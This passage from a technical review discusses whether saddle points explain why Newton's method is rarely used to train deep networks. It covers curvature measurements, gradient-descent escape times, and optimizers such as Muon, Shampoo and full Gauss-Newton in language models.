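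Saddle points can pass the test for cubic regularization. With M = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the test allows Hessian eigenvalues down to −0.015, so it accepts a strict saddle whose most negative curvature is −0.01. Degenerate saddles, such as the one x² − y³ has at the origin, pass even with zero tolerance. At the origin of the three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)², both the gradient and the Hessian are zero, so cubic regularization takes no step and the trust-region model is flat.

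Near that saddle, the algorithm can still make progress from points that pass the test. At a = b = c = t, for small t, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of about −2t, and with M = 2 a cubic step multiplies all three weights by about 2.5. But an algorithm that stops as soon as it passes the test with ε = 10⁻⁴ would stop at t = 0.0076, where the loss is still almost ½.

In linear networks with one hidden layer, an exact second-order point has the lowest possible loss under mild conditions on the data, because all the saddles are strict and all the minima are global. Deeper linear networks can also have non-strict saddles, which count as second-order points because their Hessians have no negative eigenvalues.

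## Whether saddle points explain the rarity of Newton's method in deep learning

Exact Newton steps are rare in deep learning, and saddle points are the best-known explanation. Dauphin and colleagues argued that the usual advantage of quasi-Newton methods, fast descent into a convex minimum, matters less when saddles greatly outnumber minima. In *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of their deep learning textbook, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) wrote that the proliferation of saddles "presumably explains why second-order methods have not succeeded in replacing gradient descent".

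Saddle points explain the rarity of Newton's method in deep learning only if training passes near them and they attract the second-order methods that people would use. This attraction must also be a bigger obstacle than the computation and memory the Hessian requires, the noise of mini-batches and the errors of the quadratic model.

### Whether training passes near saddles

The gradient's norm is small near a critical point, so the textbook chapter recommends plotting it during training. Its example counts against the saddle explanation, because the norm grew while a convolutional network learned to detect objects, and the error still fell to a low level. The chapter concludes that networks in practice "do not arrive at a critical point of any kind".

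That plot is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows individual gradient evaluations, which in ordinary training come from mini-batches. At an exact saddle, the gradients of the examples cancel over the whole dataset but need not cancel within a mini-batch, so a mini-batch gradient can be large even where the true gradient is zero.

The chapter also describes how progress can be slow without any saddle. A gradient step of size η changes the loss by about

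−ηgᵀg + ½η²gᵀHg,

so the loss falls only if η is below 2gᵀg/gᵀHg. In many runs gᵀg hardly shrinks, while gᵀHg grows more than tenfold. The step size must then shrink just as much, and training slows down in a narrow valley although the gradient is still long.

The clearest examples of training near a saddle come from early in a run. The textbook chapter reproduces a plot where the main obstacle is a high-loss saddle at which all the weights are zero, near the starting point. Stochastic gradient descent leaves it quickly and spends most of its time in a flat valley. Dauphin and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis by Saad and Solla in which learning stalls for longer, on a plateau where the hidden units of a network trained to imitate a "teacher" compute similar functions. Training leaves this plateau along directions of negative curvature.

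A saddle can also look like a minimum in a plot of the loss. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) proved in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions* that the average curvature along a random direction depends only on the trace of the Hessian. If a saddle has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and 900 of −1, the loss curves upward along about 95% of random directions, and a plot along two random directions will usually show a bowl. Seeing no saddles in such plots is therefore not evidence that there are none.

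### Negative curvature along the training path

Negative curvature is easier to measure than closeness to a saddle, but it is weaker evidence because a loss can also curve downward on an ordinary slope. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) trained a convolutional network with 3.3 million parameters on MNIST and computed the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian during training. The largest positive eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than the negative ones, and their directions were stable. The negative directions were unstable, and one that had negative curvature at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps.

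Alain and colleagues then moved the parameters along one eigenvector of the Hessian at a time, by α times the gradient's component in that direction. The quadratic model of the loss remained acceptable up to α = 1 along the direction of greatest positive curvature, but failed beyond about α = 0.05 along the direction of most negative curvature. The best α was close to 1/λ for positive eigenvalues but had no visible relation to λ for negative ones. This is a problem for saddle-free Newton, which uses 1/|λ| as its step size for both.

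The same experiment also suggests that ordinary training does not fully exploit directions of negative curvature. The largest reductions in loss along any single eigenvector were in these directions, and they did not shrink as training went on. Directions of positive curvature offered a larger total reduction because there were many more of them. These comparisons leave out over 99.99% of the eigenvalues, which were too close to zero to compute, and they come from one small network.

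In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured curvature at more than 3,000 points in the training of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. They rescaled the Hessian the same way their optimizer, AdamW, rescales the gradient. Negative curvature persisted throughout training, but after the initial warm-up the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one.

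Cai and colleagues also corrected a bias in earlier measurements, which used the Hessian of a single mini-batch. Mini-batch Hessians exaggerate negative curvature on average. For example, if one mini-batch has curvatures 1 and −1 along two directions, and another has −1 and 1 along the same two directions, each has a most negative eigenvalue of −1, but their average has no negative curvature.

Even weak negative curvature makes the quadratic model useless over many steps. In full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue often settles near 2/η, a state called the edge of stability. In the quadratic model, a negative eigenvalue a tenth of that size, −0.2/η, multiplies the displacement along its eigenvector by 1.2 per step, or about a thousandfold in 38 steps. Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic model diverged at every learning rate, while the real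 training runs stayed stable. Alain and colleagues' result may explain the difference, since negative curvature can't move the parameters far in a direction where the loss soon stops curving downward.

Meterez and colleagues found much stronger negative curvature in their language model than Cai and colleagues did. After rescaling by Adam, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 sequences, and significantly larger at 1,024. The eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. They suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active, because Adam divides the curvature for these neurons by a tiny number. Dividing by 10⁻⁸, for example, turns a curvature of −10⁻⁷ into −10. Meterez and colleagues trained without weight decay, unlike Cai and colleagues, but neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement.

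Neither study measured how close training came to a critical point. The results do show how much damping would shorten the steps of a method that used the true Hessian. With a ratio of a tenth, the damping constant must exceed a tenth of the largest eigenvalue. In a direction whose curvature is a millionth of the largest, the damped step is 100,000 times shorter than the Newton step. Meterez and colleagues found many eigenvalues that small, so damping would remove most of the benefit of Newton's method.

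### How quickly gradient descent escapes

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle, but their theorem does not limit how long escape takes. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Jin and colleagues (2017) constructed smooth functions on which gradient descent passes one saddle after another. While it escapes one saddle, its displacement along the direction it will need to escape the next one shrinks, so each escape takes longer than the last. If displacements shrink and grow at the same rate, the total time doubles with each saddle, and passing 30 saddles takes about 500 million times as long as passing one.

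A little noise removes this problem. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, add a small random displacement when the gradient is small, so that escape from a saddle point doesn't depend on a tiny initial displacement. The number of steps needed to reach an approximate second-order point then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Mini-batches also add noise, but it is not equally strong in all directions, as the theorem assumes it to be.

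Saddle points can explain the dominance of gradient descent only if they harm the alternatives more than they harm gradient descent. Weak negative curvature can keep gradient descent on a plateau for a long time, but these slow escapes would give researchers a reason to switch to a method that handles negative curvature correctly.

### The second-order methods in use

Saddle points do not attract the second-order methods that have come closest to wide use. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) note in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that researchers commonly replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix because the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. They also describe three newer methods that never compute the Hessian. In the table, G is the gradient for one weight matrix.

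| Method | What it does to the gradient |
|---|---|
| Adam | divides each entry by the root of its recent mean square |
| Shampoo | multiplies G by L^(−1/4) on the left and R^(−1/4) on the right, where L and R are running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG |
| SOAP | applies AdamW along the eigenvectors of Shampoo's matrices |
| Muon | averages G over recent steps and sets all its singular values to about 1 |

Without momentum, all four methods in the table move downhill. For Muon, the gradient can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ holds the singular values. The step is then −ηUVᵀ, which changes the loss, to first order, by −η times the sum of the singular values. Momentum can briefly carry the parameters uphill, but negative curvature does not make any of the four methods reverse the gradient.

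Abreu and colleagues report that Shampoo won AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms, beating Adam by 28%. They also cite a 50% improvement over AdamW with Muon in language models of up to 16 billion parameters. They count any method as second-order if it does more than rescale individual parameters. By that definition, second-order methods are no longer rare in language-model training, although methods that use the full Hessian still are.

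### Muon's escape from saddles

*Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (Long, Gu and Xie, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for the importance of saddle points. It opens by stating that very flat saddle points "fundamentally" limit the training of large language models, and gives a theorem on Muon's escape from saddle points.

A noise-free example shows why Muon might escape a saddle quickly. Suppose the loss has curvature −λ in every direction from the saddle, so the gradient is −λ times the displacement. Muon discards the gradient's size, so λ cancels and every singular value of the displacement grows by the learning rate η per step. With η = 0.01, growth from 10⁻⁶ to 1 takes 100 steps for any λ, whereas gradient descent takes longer as λ shrinks. Adam also discards the gradient's size, one entry at a time, so any advantage of Muon over Adam must come from how they handle noise.

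Long and colleagues assume that the gradient near the saddle is a low-rank signal, produced by the negative curvature, plus random noise of limited size. The signal must be spread over many rows and columns. Under these conditions, they prove that the expected time until the signal dominates Muon's step is of order

(1/(ηλ)) log(‖E‖μ₀/(λ√m)),

where ‖E‖ is the size of the noise, m is the number of rows and μ₀ measures how evenly the signal is spread. The total number of parameters D does not appear in the formula. But the time still grows as λ shrinks, so flat saddles remain slow. After that, Muon leaves the neighborhood in a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√d), where d is the smaller side of the weight matrix. This number falls as the matrix grows because the algorithm multiplies its steps by √d.

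The comparison with AdamW is less well supported. The introduction says that AdamW needs a time proportional to D/λ², but the theorem proves only a lower bound proportional to √D. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, D is about 67 million and √D is 8,192. The paper defines escape as leaving the neighborhood, yet the bound applies only when the learning rate is so small that noise alone cannot carry the parameters out of it. The paper also says that earlier bounds for gradient descent with added noise grow polynomially with the number of parameters, but the 2017 bound of Jin and colleagues grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number.

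In simulated saddles, Muon's escape time did not grow with dimension, while AdamW's grew in proportion to it unless the curvature was extremely weak. Long and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter LLaMA-type language model for 10,000 steps with each optimizer and examined one weight matrix in the tenth layer. With Muon, the gradient was spread over more directions, the loss varied about a hundred times less along its main direction, and the final loss was lower.

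This experiment is evidence that Muon changes the shape of the loss around the training path. Long and colleagues report neither Hessian eigenvalues nor any measure of distance from a critical point, so the experiment provides no evidence that either run was near a saddle. A method that handles badly scaled positive curvature better could produce the same results. The paper therefore assumes, rather than shows, that saddles limit language-model training.

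### Full Gauss-Newton in language models

If attraction to saddles were the main obstacle, removing it should clearly improve second-order training. Abreu and colleagues came close to testing this by training language models of 45 and 150 million parameters with the full Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. Without storing the matrix, they built the Gauss-Newton quadratic model of the loss at each step, minimized it approximately with many small Muon steps, and then used a line search on the true loss. They also tested a layerwise version that ignored all interactions between layers.

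The next table shows how many steps the larger model needed to reach a loss of 3.25. The batches were so large that enlarging them further would hardly have reduced the number of steps.

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
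| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | 35 billion |

Gauss-Newton needed less than a fifth as many steps as SOAP, but this advantage depended on the batch size. With a fixed budget of 3 billion tokens, the two performed about equally at batch sizes up to 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW's loss was above 4.4. AdamW reached 3.4 with the same data when it used batches of 1.2 million tokens.

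The step counts also omit most of the computation, because each Gauss-Newton step on 240 million tokens contained about 1,800 sequential Muon steps of about 131,000 tokens each. Abreu and colleagues point out that Muon applied directly to the true loss, with the same small batches, sets an upper limit on what their method can achieve. Their version also ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training. They present it as a study of what better curvature information could achieve, not as a practical optimizer.

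The experiment does not fully settle the role of saddle points. All runs began after an AdamW warm-up, which skipped the early phase when saddles are most likely to matter, and none used the true Hessian.

The layerwise result is surprising because Granziol and Juarev found that keeping only the diagonal blocks of a language model's Hessian gives errors as large as the Hessian itself. But the two studies approximate different matrices, and a poor approximation of the Hessian may still give good steps. With piecewise linear activations, for instance, all the negative curvature comes from interactions between layers, so dropping those interactions can improve a Newton step even though it makes the approximation less accurate.

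### Cost, noise and the quadratic model

The simplest explanation other than saddle points is that Newton's method requires too much memory and computation. The Hessian is too large to store, and a Newton step can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products. Shampoo and Muon avoid both problems by working with matrices whose dimensions are no larger than the longer side of each weight matrix.

Noise is a separate obstacle that would remain even if computing the Hessian took no compute. The textbook chapter estimates that gradient methods work with batches of about 100 examples, while methods that compute H⁻¹g need about 10,000. Averaging over 100 times as many examples reduces the error only tenfold, and dividing by small eigenvalues amplifies the remaining error. This is consistent with the results of Abreu and colleagues, in which full Gauss-Newton outperformed SOAP only at very large batch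 sizes.

The quadratic model's errors, which are largest early in training, are another obstacle. Some of the error comes from approximating the loss function rather than the network. Meterez and colleagues compared their quadratic with a model that linearizes the network but keeps the exact cross-entropy. Starting 70% of the way through training with one sequence per batch, the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for 1% of the token budget, and the other model did so for 4.5%. But Abreu and colleagues found that keeping the exact cross-entropy hardly improved training, so this part of the error may matter little in practice.

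Gradient-flat regions are another alternative to the saddle-point explanation, because they can stall a Newton-type method where there is no saddle point. Newton's method is attractive elsewhere because it converges quickly near a minimum, but this helps little if training never gets close to one. According to the textbook chapter, training often stops while the gradient is still large because the error on held-out data has stopped improving.

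### The best case for each view

The strongest evidence that saddle points explain the rarity of Newton's method comes from networks so small that the rival explanations hardly apply. Most of Rowan's runs ended at zero output, and Coetzee and Stonick's damped Newton method found far more saddles than minima. Cheaper hardware and larger batches would not have helped in either case. In large networks, negative curvature persists throughout training, and guarding against it removes much of the speed of a method based on the true Hessian.

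The best argument against this explanation is that Newton-type methods that are not attracted to strict saddles existed before the 2014 papers identified saddles as a problem. BFGS and Gauss-Newton are decades older than those papers, and Martens applied Hessian-free optimization to deep networks in 2010. These methods did not replace gradient descent either, so their failure to do so needs another explanation. Noise and the amount of computation required are better candidates. Shampoo and Muon fit this view, because they made matrix preconditioning practical by reducing the computation it needs, without using negative curvature.
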